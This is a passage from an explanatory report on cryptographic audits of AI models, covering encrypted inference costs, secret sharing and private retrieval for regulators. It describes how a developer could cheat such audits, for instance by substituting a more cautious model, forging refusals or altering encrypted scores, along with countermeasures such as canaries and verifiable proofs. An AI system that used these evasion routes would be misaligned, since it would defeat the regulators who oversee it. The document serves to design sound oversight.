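Each rescaling uses up part of the ciphertext's capacity, which OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 5* compares to a petrol tank that every multiplication drains. A calculation with ten multiplications in a row, 30 bits of precision after the point and 10 before it needs a capacity of 10 × 30 + 40 = 340 bits. Greater capacity makes each operation slower, partly because the ciphertexts must also be longer to remain secure. The capacity needed grows with the number of successive multiplications, called the depth. Calculating *x*<sup>8</sup> by repeated squaring (*x*², *x*⁴, *x*<sup>8</sup>) has a depth of only three.

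Bootstrapping restores the capacity for further computation on encrypted numbers, but it is slow and adds some error. A developer running a large model has to bootstrap many times. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) bootstrap both between and within the 32 layers of an encrypted version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*).

CKKS makes up for some of this cost by packing many numbers into one ciphertext, which typically has 32,768 slots, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*. The developer can do three things with a packed ciphertext:

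- add another list of numbers to it, slot by slot
- multiply it by another list, slot by slot
- rotate it, moving every number along by the same number of slots.

These operations can produce the weighted sums that make up most of a language model's computation. Suppose a ciphertext holds the activations (3, 4, 5, 1) and the developer's weights are (2, 3, 1, 2). Multiplying slot by slot gives (6, 12, 5, 2). To add these up, the developer rotates the list by two places to get (5, 2, 6, 12) and adds the result to the original, giving (11, 14, 11, 14). Rotating that by one place and adding again gives 25 in every slot. The same method adds up 32,768 numbers with only 15 rotations.

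Rotations are among the slowest operations in CKKS, so much of the research is about arranging numbers to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues put numbers that need adding together into the same slot of different ciphertexts, where one ordinary addition is enough. This and related changes removed 2,448 rotations from the softmax and normalisation steps of BERT, a small language model from 2018. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs BERT 24.5 times as fast as an earlier system was reported to.

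### Replacing functions with polynomials

Language models are awkward to encrypt because they also use functions that CKKS can't compute. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that has three such functions in each layer:

- **Softmax** turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The model uses these to decide how much each word should draw on the others. It requires exponentials and division.
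- **Normalisation** keeps activations at a similar size by dividing them by their typical magnitude. It requires division and a square root.
- **The activation function** changes each number in a non-linear way. Llama uses SiLU, which is *x*/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The developer has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial, a formula such as *x*/2 + *x*²/4 − *x*⁴/48 that uses only addition and multiplication. This polynomial approximates SiLU well near zero. At *x* = 1 it gives 0.729, and the true value is 0.731. But at *x* = 6 it gives −15, and the true value is 5.99. Every polynomial approximation becomes inaccurate outside some range, so the developer must choose a range that covers the numbers the model will produce.

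The size of the range and the permitted error determine the polynomial's degree, its highest power of *x*. Fan and colleagues give a standard result for how high a degree is sufficient:

*d* ≥ *h* (*C*/τ)<sup>1/*s*</sup>

Here *d* is the degree, *h* is half the width of the range and τ is the largest permitted error. *C* and *s* depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the width of the range doubles this degree. If *s* is 2, cutting the permitted error to a quarter also doubles it. The formula gives an upper limit on the degree required, and very smooth functions can need a much lower one.

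For SiLU, the researchers first set a maximum error of 2<sup>−12</sup>, or about 0.00024. The degrees of the polynomials in the 32 layers then totaled 2,048, an average of 64 per layer. Raising the permitted error to 0.01993 cut the total to 736, or 23 per layer, and the average depth from about 6.2 successive multiplications to 4.8. They chose the larger error after adding random errors to the unencrypted model and finding that it predicted text about as well as before.

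The same approach hardly helped with normalisation. Allowing about 40 times as much error only reduced the total degree for the first normalisation step in each layer from 8,032 to 7,962. The inverse square root rises very steeply near zero, which may be why it needs such high degrees.

Developers can also reduce the range of values a polynomial has to cover, which is wide because large language models produce a few activations that are much bigger than the rest. Some of these large activations come from special markers at the start of the text. The developer can process a fixed set of these markers in advance, without encryption, because they don't depend on the regulator's question. Other large activations always appear in the same few positions in the list of activations. The developer can spread these over many positions by multiplying the weights by suitable matrices beforehand, which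 doesn't change the model's output.

For softmax, Fan and colleagues divide the scores by a power of two, take exponentials, and then repeatedly square the results and scale them to add up to 1. For example, the scores 0 and −4 have softmax shares of 0.982 and 0.018. Dividing by four gives 0 and −1, with exponentials of 1 and 0.368. Squaring and scaling gives 0.881 and 0.119, and doing it again gives 0.982 and 0.018. The polynomial for the exponential has to cover only the range from −1 to 0, but each round of squaring and scaling uses more depth. Most layers of their model need two rounds, and the last needs five.

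The researchers chose their ranges by running the model on sample text and widening the observed ranges by a factor of 1.2. Other inputs could still produce numbers outside those ranges. An audit may be more likely than ordinary use to do this, since its questions are often deliberately unusual. The developer couldn't see that a number had gone out of range, because the number would be encrypted. The regulator might get a nonsensical answer or, worse, a plausible wrong one.

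Even when everything stays in range, the regulator is testing an approximation of the model. Without encryption, replacing the functions with polynomials raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79, but the test used just 1,016 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's table has a placeholder instead of a perplexity for the encrypted model, so the only evidence of that model's accuracy is that it predicted the expected next token in three runs of a single test. A regulator would need to compare the approximate model with the original on many more inputs, particularly when a small difference in a score could change a decision.

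TFHE, another family of schemes, avoids polynomials by looking up a function's value in an encrypted table. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) proposes this approach on the grounds that polynomials are the main bottleneck in CKKS. But when Fan and colleagues measured one layer of a Llama model adapted from an earlier system, the three functions took only about 9% of the time and matrix multiplication took 76%, though the 9% excludes the bootstrapping that these functions help make necessary.

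### What the encryption guarantees

If the developer wrote two questions of the same length and the regulator encrypted one of them, the developer couldn't tell which one it was with noticeably better odds than a coin toss. This guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. For Paillier's scheme, the problem is closely related to factoring *n*, and for CKKS, it involves recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error.

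The encryption doesn't hide how many questions there are or, in the Llama system, how long each one is. It also restricts how the program can run. As Gentry explains, the developer has to process all the encrypted data, because skipping any would reveal that the skipped data didn't matter, and has to fix the length of the output in advance. A developer couldn't tell when an encrypted chatbot had finished its answer, so the chatbot would have to generate the same number of words each time.

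The developer's weights are less protected. They stay on its own machines, but the results may reveal something about them. In the lending example, the regulator knows the random values 2 and 3 and could use them to learn about the lender's formula from the ciphertext 817. The lender can prevent this by multiplying 817 by a fresh encryption of zero, which changes the randomness but not the score.

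The Llama system does not try to protect the model, whose weights are already public. The user converts each word into its initial list of numbers, then encrypts the list. The table for this conversion is part of the model's weights, so a developer with a secret model would have to hand over the table or do the conversion under encryption.

Homomorphic encryption also doesn't show that the developer carried out the agreed computation. Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious developer and exclude a malicious one. In the Paillier example, the developer could multiply its result, 146, by 36² to get 566 (modulo 1,225). The regulator would decrypt this as 9 instead of 7 and could not detect the change from the ciphertext.

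A malicious developer can target its changes without reading the data. Suppose the developer is a lender, and each encrypted loan application includes a 1 if the applicant is a woman and a 0 if not. The lender can raise that ciphertext to the fifth power and multiply it into the encrypted score, which adds five points to the score only if the applicant is a woman. This may shrink the approval gap that the regulator measures.

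In the weapons test, the developer could ignore the 1,000 encrypted questions and use the public key to encrypt "I can't help with that" 1,000 times. The regulator would then record a perfect refusal rate. The regulator can catch this by including some harmless questions, which the developer can't tell apart from the others. But this wouldn't catch a developer that ran a more cautious model than the one it sells, because that model could answer the harmless questions normally and refuse the rest.

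## Running a whole model on encrypted questions

The developer can also encrypt its weights and have the regulator run the model, instead of running it on the regulator's encrypted questions. Whichever party encrypts holds the only key.

| | Regulator encrypts its questions | Developer encrypts its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Developer | Regulator |
| Who holds the key | Regulator | Developer |
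| Who can read the result | Regulator | Developer, unless the regulator disguises it first |
| How the developer could cheat | Run a different model or alter the encrypted answers | Encrypt a different model or misreport the decrypted answers |
| How the regulator could cheat | Ask questions designed to extract the weights | Get the developer to decrypt the weights |

Encrypting the weights can work for small models. The lender in the Paillier example could encrypt the 2 and the 3 in its scoring formula. The regulator would combine the encrypted weights with the test applicant's details, and the lender would decrypt the score, 18.

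A lender that sees the score can also misreport it. The regulator can hide the score by adding a secret random number, say 500, before sending it for decryption. If the score is 18, the lender decrypts 518 and the regulator subtracts 500. The lender can still return a false number, but it no longer knows which scores are worth changing.

A malicious regulator could also use this disguise to steal weights. It could add 500 to an encrypted weight instead of a score, and the lender would decrypt 502 without noticing. The regulator would then subtract 500 to get the weight. The lender can limit the theft by capping the number of decryptions. With 32,768 numbers in each CKKS ciphertext, 1,000 decryptions could reveal at most 33 million weights, or 0.4% of a model with 8 billion.

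Encrypted weights are much less practical for language models. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of a CKKS ciphertext. By that formula, each weight would take about 160 bytes if the ciphertext had room for four successive multiplications. A model with 8 billion weights would then need about 1.3 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. The regulator would also need its own powerful computers, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one. The main attraction of encrypting the weights is that the developer has to hand over a fixed set and can't switch models between questions. But the large language-model systems that researchers have tested in 2026 encrypt the questions instead.

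### Reading a prompt

Researchers often test these systems on Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. In September, Fan and colleagues reported that their system, Themis, processed a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. An older method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same model and hardware.

Much of the improvement came from preparing the weights more efficiently. Before the developer can multiply a weight by an encrypted number, it has to convert the weight into the format CKKS uses. In one layer, these multiplications took 41.4 seconds with the older method, including 30.3 seconds for the conversion. Themis reuses converted weights, which cut the conversion time to 1.1 seconds.

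By November, TurboFHE, a program by You and colleagues, had reduced the total to 94.5 seconds on one H100. It also plans how to spread the work over several GPUs, and with eight H100s it took 25.3 seconds. That is only 3.7 times as fast as one, partly because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. A single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, was faster than the expensive H100, taking 85.3 seconds.

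Running 1,000 prompts at 94.5 seconds each would take one GPU about 26 hours. A regulator with eight GPUs could finish in just over three hours by running different prompts on each GPU, compared with seven hours if every prompt were split across all eight. The faster method would also be cheaper, at about $80 assuming a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

Without encryption, the model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 2 trillion for a 128-token prompt. An H100 can do that in around five milliseconds, so the 1,000 prompts would take about five seconds. By this rough estimate, encryption makes the job take about 20,000 times as long.

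These times cover only processing the prompt, which produces the model's final activations. Scoring every possible next token requires multiplying those activations by another table of about 525 million weights. The developer can do this under encryption, with extra computation, or give the regulator the table. Either way, one run gives the scores for choosing only one token.

That is enough for an audit with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, because the regulator can compare the scores for "yes" and "no". It isn't enough for the weapons test, because an answer that begins with "I" could continue "can't help with that" or "would start by heating the mixture".

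### Writing an answer

Each token in an answer depends on all the tokens before it. Ordinary chatbots avoid reprocessing the preceding text by storing some of their intermediate results in a key-value cache. Earlier encrypted systems packed their numbers in ways that made such a cache hard to extend, so they would have had to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) found a way of packing the numbers so that adding to the store takes little computation. They added up timings for separate parts of the model and estimated that Llama-3-8B would then take 1.61 minutes to write one token on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Bootstrapping accounts for over half of that time.

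At that speed, an answer of 200 tokens would take 5.4 hours, and 1,000 such answers would take about 5,400 GPU-hours. More GPUs would let the regulator run more questions at once, but the model would still have to generate the tokens within each answer one after another.

Even a short refusal would take this long, because every encrypted answer has to be the same length. The regulator could decrypt each token as it arrives and tell the developer when to stop. But the developer would then learn the length of every answer and could probably guess how many requests its model had refused.

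Cutting every answer off after 20 tokens would be safer and would reduce the estimate to about 540 GPU-hours. The regulator could still recognise most refusals, but it would miss a model that refuses at first and then gives the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues' system, MOAI, saves time by packing many inputs into the same ciphertexts. Their component timings for Llama-3-8B add up to about 27 seconds per token, averaged over a batch of one-token inputs with no earlier text to process. Their packing method suggests that a full batch holds 32,768 such inputs. If so, an audit of 1,000 questions would leave 97% of the space empty, and the average time would rise to about 15 minutes per token for each question, far more than Yu and colleagues' 1.61 minutes.

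The following extrapolations assume that computing time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and weights. They use the H100 timing from You et al. for reading and the A100 timing from Yu et al. for writing.

| Audit | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 prompts, 8 billion weights | 26 | $80 |
| Writing 1,000 answers of 20 tokens, 8 billion weights | 540 | $1,600 |
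| Writing 1,000 answers of 200 tokens, 8 billion weights | 5,400 | $16,000 |
| 100 agent tasks of 50,000 tokens, 8 billion weights | 134,000 | $400,000 |
| Reading 1,000 prompts, 400 billion weights | 1,300 | $4,000 |
| Writing 1,000 answers of 200 tokens, 400 billion weights | 270,000 | $800,000 |

A regulator could afford to test full answers from a model the size of Llama-3-8B. The $16,000 is a small fraction of the $400,000 in computing credits that the outside investigators used at OpenAI. But leading commercial models are probably much larger, and the estimates for them may be too low. Many large models save computation by using only a small part of their weights for each token. Encryption would remove this saving because the choice of weights depends on the text, which is hidden, so the developer would have to use all the weights for every token.

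Agent tasks are the least practical. A task of 50,000 tokens would take about 56 days on one GPU. According to Yu and colleagues, the encrypted cache takes about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, so this task would need around 830 gigabytes. The agent also couldn't use ordinary tools while its requests were encrypted, so the regulator would have to decrypt each command or web search, carry it out, and encrypt the result.

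### Checking which model answered

The regulator's key will decrypt an answer from any model, so a malicious developer could substitute a more cautious model to pass the audit, or a smaller one to save computing time. Yu and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, assume that the developer follows the agreed steps. The paper by You and colleagues concentrates on speed and doesn't specify what either side might do.

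Encryption makes canaries more useful, because the developer can't recognise them. Suppose the regulator sends 50 of its 1,000 weapons requests to the public chatbot as an ordinary customer, then includes the same 50 in the encrypted audit and compares the answers. If a substitute model answers 10% of such requests differently, the chance that at least one of the 50 reveals the substitution is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 99.5%.

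The regulator could not keep those 50 questions secret, since the developer can read whatever reaches its public chatbot. It would also have to allow for innocent differences, because chatbots vary their answers, the public version may have extra filters, and the encrypted version is only an approximation.

Verifiable homomorphic encryption would give stronger evidence. With each encrypted answer, the developer would send a proof that it had applied the agreed function to the ciphertexts it received. If the developer had also committed to its weights, the proof could show that the committed model produced the answer. Themis, TurboFHE, Cachemir and MOAI don't include such proofs.

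Adding proofs to encrypted runs would probably take a great deal of computing. Each proof would have to cover every step of the encrypted computation, including bootstrapping, and that computation is already thousands of times larger than the original. Proofs for unencrypted runs take much less computing, but the developer normally sees the questions.

Some methods that need less computation hide test inputs among the packed numbers and check whether the answers to them are correct. A regulator that doesn't know the weights can't work out the correct answers. It can put the same question in several positions and compare the results, but this only catches a developer that alters the answers in some positions. If the developer uses the wrong model throughout, the answers will still match.

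### What the regulator can learn about the weights

Yu and colleagues aim to keep the developer's weights secret as well as the user's input, and say that their protocol is as secure as CKKS. But CKKS protects data only from people who don't have the key. In an audit, the regulator has the key, so CKKS doesn't stop the regulator from learning about the weights.

How much the regulator learns depends partly on what the developer returns. If the developer returns the final activations, the regulator gets 4,096 internal numbers for each position in the text, which is much more than a customer sees. Returning scores for every possible next token could also let the regulator reconstruct the model's last layer. The developer can reveal less by returning only the chosen token, but it then has to select that token under encryption.

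The noise in a ciphertext can also reveal information about the computation that produced it. An encrypted system has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing to the key holder except the answer. The developer usually achieves this by adding fresh random noise large enough to hide the old noise.

This is difficult with CKKS because the noise affects the last digits of the answer. For strong protection, the fresh noise might have to be about a trillion times as large as the old, which would wipe out about 12 decimal digits. Fan and colleagues found an error of about 0.0001 in a typical bootstrapping step, and noise a trillion times larger would hide the answer too. The developer would have to compute with far more precision, which requires larger ciphertexts and more time, or accept weaker protection. Even perfect circuit privacy wouldn't limit what the regulator could infer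 from the answers themselves.

*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a system that instead splits the computation between the model's provider and the data's owner. The provider multiplies encrypted DNA data by the model's weights and sends intermediate results to the owner. The owner decrypts them, calculates softmax and other functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data exactly, and encrypts the results again. With a model of 0.1 billion weights, processing one input of 103 tokens took 6,683 seconds and produced the same label as without encryption.

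They acknowledge that this doesn't protect the weights. At one point in each layer, the data's owner knows both the 768 inputs to a multiplication and its outputs. Each token gives the owner one equation per output, so eight prompts of 103 tokens would probably be enough to solve for the weights in that multiplication.

The regulator also has to avoid revealing its secret key. Decrypting a CKKS ciphertext (*a*, *b*) means calculating *b* + *as*, where *s* is the key. The developer already has *a* and *b*, so if the regulator shows it the exact decrypted value, perhaps to settle a dispute, the developer can solve for *s* and read every question. The regulator should therefore add noise to any values it releases, or give only its verdict.

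### Borderline verdicts

Because CKKS computes an approximation of the model, encryption can change some answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened with BERT on three classification tasks:

| Task | Answers that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 4 of 1,822 | 0.2% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 27 of 5,464 | 0.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 42 of 3,001 | 1.4% |

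BERT's overall accuracy hardly fell, because some of the changes corrected mistakes. On RTE, it went from 65.7% to 65.5%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the same task fell more, from 84.2% to 82.2%.

Small changes like these could reverse a close audit result. The lending model in the earlier example exceeds the limit on its approval gap by one percentage point. If encryption changed 1.4% of its 400 decisions, or about six, each change would move the gap by half a point. If each were equally likely to widen or narrow the gap, the lender would have a 34% chance of passing. At the lowest rate in the table, only one decision would change and the lender would still fail.

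More accurate approximations help. When Yu and colleagues used deeper calculations for the functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data, Llama-3-8B scored 71.6% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, compared with 71.3% for the original. Individual answers may still have changed, even though the average scores were similar. When a model is writing text, one changed word can change the rest of the answer.

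Before the audit, the developer could run both the original and the approximate model unencrypted on questions that aren't secret, and count how often their verdicts differ. The regulator could use that rate as a margin of error and retest any model whose result falls within it of the limit. These questions should include some about weapons, since a margin measured on film reviews might be too small.

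### Splitting the secrets between servers

Secure multi-party computation can avoid these approximation errors. In its simplest version, called secret sharing, the owner of a number splits it into random shares that add up to the number and divides them among several servers.

Suppose a developer's weight is 6 and the regulator's test input is 7. The servers calculate modulo 100, so they keep only the last two digits of each result.

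| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 58 | 91 | 57 | 206, or 6 |
| Input | 20 | 70 | 17 | 107, or 7 |

Server A gets shares 1 and 2 of each number, server B gets shares 2 and 3, and server C gets shares 3 and 1. No server can work out either number, because the share it lacks could be anything from 0 to 99. To add the two numbers, the servers add the matching shares.

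To multiply them, the servers have to multiply every share of the weight by every share of the input, which gives nine products. At least one server has the two shares needed for each product, so they can divide the nine between them:

- Server A calculates 58 × 20 + 58 × 70 + 91 × 20 = 7,040, and keeps 40.
- Server B calculates 91 × 70 + 91 × 17 + 57 × 70 = 11,907, and keeps 7.
- Server C calculates 57 × 17 + 57 × 20 + 58 × 17 = 3,095, and keeps 95.

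These add up to 142, or 42 modulo 100, which is 6 × 7. Before the next multiplication, the servers must exchange disguised versions of their results so that each again holds two shares. A neural network needs many of these exchanges, so the speed of the connection matters as well as the speed of the computers.

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) uses this method for fairness audits. The developer splits its weights between the servers, and the regulator splits its test cases, including each person's sex and true outcome. The servers run the model on the shares, count the decisions for each group and calculate the fairness measure. They send their shares of the result to the regulator, which adds them to get the fairness measure. The result and the number of people of each sex in the audit stay hidden from the servers.

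Pentyala and colleagues tested PrivFair on a credit model with 47 weights and 200 applicants, and on a model with 1.48 million weights that recognises emotions in photographs, using 56 images. Its predictions were the same as without encryption. The time depended heavily on the number of servers and on how far they could trust one another:

| | Credit model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, all following the steps | 1.4 seconds | 30 seconds |
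| Three servers, one possibly malicious | 6.4 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Two servers, both following the steps | 3.3 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Two servers, one possibly malicious | 4 minutes | 11.9 hours |

Running the image model took up nearly all of the time. In the slowest case, calculating the fairness measure took less than four minutes of the 11.9 hours. For a small lending model, even the strictest version is fast enough to be practical.

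The three-server versions are much faster but require that no two server operators collude. In the example above, any two operators together hold all three shares and could reconstruct both the weight and the input. The regulator and the developer could each run one server, but they would need a third operator whom neither could bribe or pressure. Two operators that kept their shares could also combine them years after the audit. Pentyala and colleagues ran their servers on Google's cloud, which was fine for measuring speed, but a real audit would need operators independent of one another.

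With two servers, the regulator and the developer can each run one without trusting anyone else. That version is far too slow for language models. Pentyala and colleagues say the time grows in proportion to the number of weights. A single input to a model with 8 billion weights would take about 48 days if one server might be malicious, based on a crude extrapolation from the image model. Newer protocols would probably be faster, and language models are structured differently from image models.

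Zhu and colleagues' EncFormer speeds up the two-party version by combining it with homomorphic encryption. The regulator encrypts its question and keeps the key, and the developer does the large multiplications on the ciphertexts. For functions that CKKS can't compute, the two sides switch to secret shares. If an encrypted activation is 7, for example, the developer adds a random number, say 30. The regulator decrypts 37, the developer keeps −30, and neither learns that the activation is 7. This reveals much less about the weights than Galanopoulos and colleagues' method, in which the key holder sees the activations.

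On average, EncFormer was between 1.3 and 9.8 times as fast as three earlier hybrids. On BERT, it was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as systems that use only homomorphic encryption. Communication is still a burden. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, the two sides must exchange about 9 megabytes for one multiplication step in BERT's widest layer with a 128-token prompt. Each layer also needs at least seven rounds of messages. If Llama-3-8B needed seven rounds in each of its 32 layers, the two sides would spend about 18 seconds per token waiting for messages on the slowest connection that Zhu and colleagues considered.

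EncFormer has two serious weaknesses for audits. It assumes that both sides follow the agreed steps, and it doesn't run the original model. For instance, it replaces softmax with a simpler calculation that adds a constant to each score, raises the sum to the fifth power and divides by a fixed number. The developer has to retrain the model to work with these substitutes. The retrained model is nearly as accurate as the original on several standard tests, but a regulator couldn't be sure that it refuses the same weapons requests.

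### Making the developer use the same model

The developer can supply the wrong weights even when the servers compute everything correctly. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that a party to a private audit may change its inputs, deliberately or by accident, so that they no longer match those used for the original decision. The servers hold only shares of the inputs, so they can't detect the change.

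Their system, Arc, uses receipts to prevent this. During training, it creates a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to its training data. When a customer gets a decision, Arc adds the customer's data and the decision to the receipt. If the customer later asks for an audit, the servers check the developer's weights and training data against the receipt before running the agreed test.

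For example, a woman who was refused a loan in March could ask in October whether the lender's model treats women unfairly. The lender would have to supply the model that made the March decision, even if it now uses a different one. Receipts also restrict the regulator, because the servers accept audit requests only for decisions that the system actually made.

Arc tolerates malicious parties as long as at least one server is honest. Some faster versions need most of the servers to be honest. A developer that expects to fail the audit might try to crash it, so Arc requires a protocol that lets the other servers identify whoever stopped it.

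Checking the inputs used to take a lot of computation. Arc, Lycklama and colleagues' method, is up to 10,000 times as fast as the alternatives they tested, which use hash functions or other kinds of commitment. But Arc doesn't speed up the rest of the computation, so it is more practical for a credit model than for a chatbot. The developer also has to issue the receipts when it makes its decisions, and most probably wouldn't do that unless a regulator required it.

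## Encrypting only the question choice or the totals

Encrypting a whole model run takes a lot of computation because every multiplication in the model has to be done on ciphertexts. If the developer runs the model normally and encryption covers only what happens to the answers afterwards, the computation that encryption adds no longer depends on the size of the model. Secretly picking one yes-or-no answer out of a million takes about a millisecond, whether the answers came from a credit model with 47 weights or a chatbot with 400 billion.

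R²esPIR, which Godinot and colleagues published in August, uses this shortcut to hide which of a developer's answers the regulator reads. LinkedIn uses the same shortcut to measure how its ranking systems treat racial groups, with encryption that reveals only group totals.

### Retrieving answers in secret

An R²esPIR audit has three steps:

1. The regulator and the developer agree on a large set of test cases. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until both accept it as representative.
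2. The developer runs its model on every case and commits to the resulting table of answers.
3. The regulator picks a random subset, retrieves those answers without revealing which they are, and calculates the fairness gap.

The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table holds six loan decisions, with 1 for an approval, and the regulator wants the one in row 2, column 2:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
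|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

R²esPIR relies on a retrieval scheme by de Castro and Lee (2024), in *VeriSimplePIR*, which extends an earlier one by Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*. It has four stages:

- **Commitment:** the developer multiplies its table by a public table of random numbers and sends the regulator the product, called a digest. Nobody knows a feasible way to find a second valid table with the same digest.
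- **Query:** the regulator encrypts the list (0, 1, 0), in which the 1 marks the column it wants.
- **Answer:** the developer multiplies each row by the encrypted list and adds up the results. Row 1 gives 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, and row 2 gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. The developer sees only ciphertexts, which it sends back.
- **Recovery:** the regulator decrypts (0, 1), which is the whole second column, and reads the second entry.

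The developer can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, and it processes the whole table for every query, so it learns neither the column nor the row.

A malicious developer might reply from a different table. It might also spoil some entries and watch whether the regulator complains, which would show that the regulator had read them. The regulator therefore prepares a secret check. It picks a random 0 or 1 for each row, say (1, 1), and has the developer add up the chosen rows under encryption, which gives (1, 1, 2). Suppose a later query encrypts to (7, 3, 5). An honest developer replies with 7 + 5 = 12 for row 1 and 3 + 5 = 8 for row 2. These add up to 20, matching 1×7 + 1×3 + 2×5. If the developer replies with 12 and 9, the sum is 21 and the regulator rejects the reply.

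A false reply has at most a 50% chance of passing one such check, so 40 checks reduce its chance of passing them all to less than one in a trillion. The regulator can reuse the checks until a reply fails, but then has to prepare new ones because the failure may have revealed something about them.

Godinot and colleagues timed retrievals from tables of several sizes:

| Size of table | Yes-or-no answers it can hold | Time per retrieval | Data exchanged |
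|---|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB | 1 million | 1.1 milliseconds | 8 KiB |
| 128 MiB | 1.1 billion | 28 milliseconds | 290 KiB |
| 1 GiB | 8.6 billion | 117 milliseconds | 855 KiB |
| 8 GiB | 69 billion | 3.6 seconds | 2.4 MiB |

These times exclude the preparation, which takes about 200 seconds on one processor core for an 8 GB table, according to de Castro and Lee. The regulator must also store about 800 MB for that table. For a lender's 2,000 test applications, the preparation and storage would be negligible, and 400 retrievals would take less than half a second.

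The main drawback is having to run the model on questions that the regulator never looks at. If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions so that the regulator can secretly read 1,000, the audit takes 100 times as much computing as an ordinary test. Encrypting the run would still take far more, roughly 20,000 times the computing of an unencrypted run in the earlier estimate for Llama-3-8B.

### How much hiding the subset helps

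In the lending example, a developer that knows which 400 answers count has to falsify only two to bring its six-point gap within the five-point limit. The two sides could instead agree on 2,000 applications, half from women and with the same approval rates as the original 400, and the regulator could secretly retrieve 200 answers for each sex.

Godinot and colleagues prove that the developer can pass with probability 1 − δ if it changes this many answers:

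(*d* − ε + γ) × *N*<sub>min</sub>, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*<sub>min</sub>)

Here *d* is the true gap, ε is the limit, and *N*<sub>min</sub> and *n*<sub>min</sub> are the sizes of the smaller group in the agreed set and in the hidden subset. For a 95% chance of passing, γ is 0.21, so the formula gives (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 changes.

The rise from two changes to 220 makes detection more likely only because of γ, not because the set is larger. Without γ, the developer would change 10 answers out of 2,000, which is the same 0.5% as two out of 400. A canary's chance of exposing the developer depends on this percentage, so it would be no higher than before. γ allows for chance in which 400 answers are hidden. The gap among them may be larger than the gap among all 2,000, so a developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to overcorrect.

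The theorem also gives a sufficient number of changes, which may not be the smallest. In this example the developer can't meet its condition, because that would mean reducing the gap to 5 − 21 = −16 points, and a gap can't be smaller than zero. The best the developer can do is remove the gap by changing 60 answers, or 3%. By a normal approximation, that gives it about an 80% chance of passing. Five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, would then expose the developer 11% of the time, compared with 2% when it knew the audit set.

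A developer that accepts more risk can change fewer answers. With 10 changes, it would have about an even chance of passing, and the canaries would expose it only 2% of the time. The formula can also greatly overstate how many changes a cautious developer needs. If the limit is 10 points and the true gap is 11, the theorem's condition is still impossible to meet, but about 76 changes would give the developer a 95% chance of passing.

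Sampling error affects honest developers too. A lender with a true gap of four points, which is within the limit, would fail about 40% of the time, and a lender with a gap of six points that changed nothing would pass more than 40% of the time. The regulator can make its verdict more reliable by retrieving more answers, but the developer then has less need to overcorrect. If the regulator retrieved all 2,000 answers, there would be no sampling error, and hiding its choice would achieve nothing.

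### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues trained models on data about credit card customers, criminal defendants and posts on Twitter. For seven combinations of dataset and group, they calculated how many answers a developer would have to change to hide half of its model's gap. The hidden subset was half of the agreed set. These are four of the seven:

| Data and groups | Smaller group's share | Changes if the subset is known | Changes if it is hidden | Detection by 50 canaries, known | Detection by 50 canaries, hidden |
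|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, by race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Defendants, by sex | 19% | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Card customers, by sex | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

With only five canaries, hiding the subset roughly doubled the chance of detection in every case. But the doubling comes from an assumption the researchers made. In all seven cases, the limit was too small to meet the theorem's condition, so they assumed that the developer would remove the whole gap instead of half of it, which doubles the percentage of answers changed. If they had set the limit at a tenth of the gap, hiding the subset would have raised that percentage by only about 11%. They calculated the detection rates from their formulas and didn't simulate an attack.

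Unbalanced groups help a cheating developer here too. If the 2,000 loan applications included only 200 from women, the lender could remove the six-point gap by changing 12 answers instead of 60, and a regulator using five canaries would catch it only about 2% of the time. The regulator should therefore insist on an agreed set with plenty of cases from each group. Godinot and colleagues also suggest making the developer answer for the smaller group first. This could force it to make later changes in the larger group, where it needs more of them to close the gap. However, the order might reveal something about the regulator's plans.

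### What each side learns from the retrieval

The developer reads every question in the agreed set, so R²esPIR would hide only which of the regulator's weapons requests counted, not the requests themselves.

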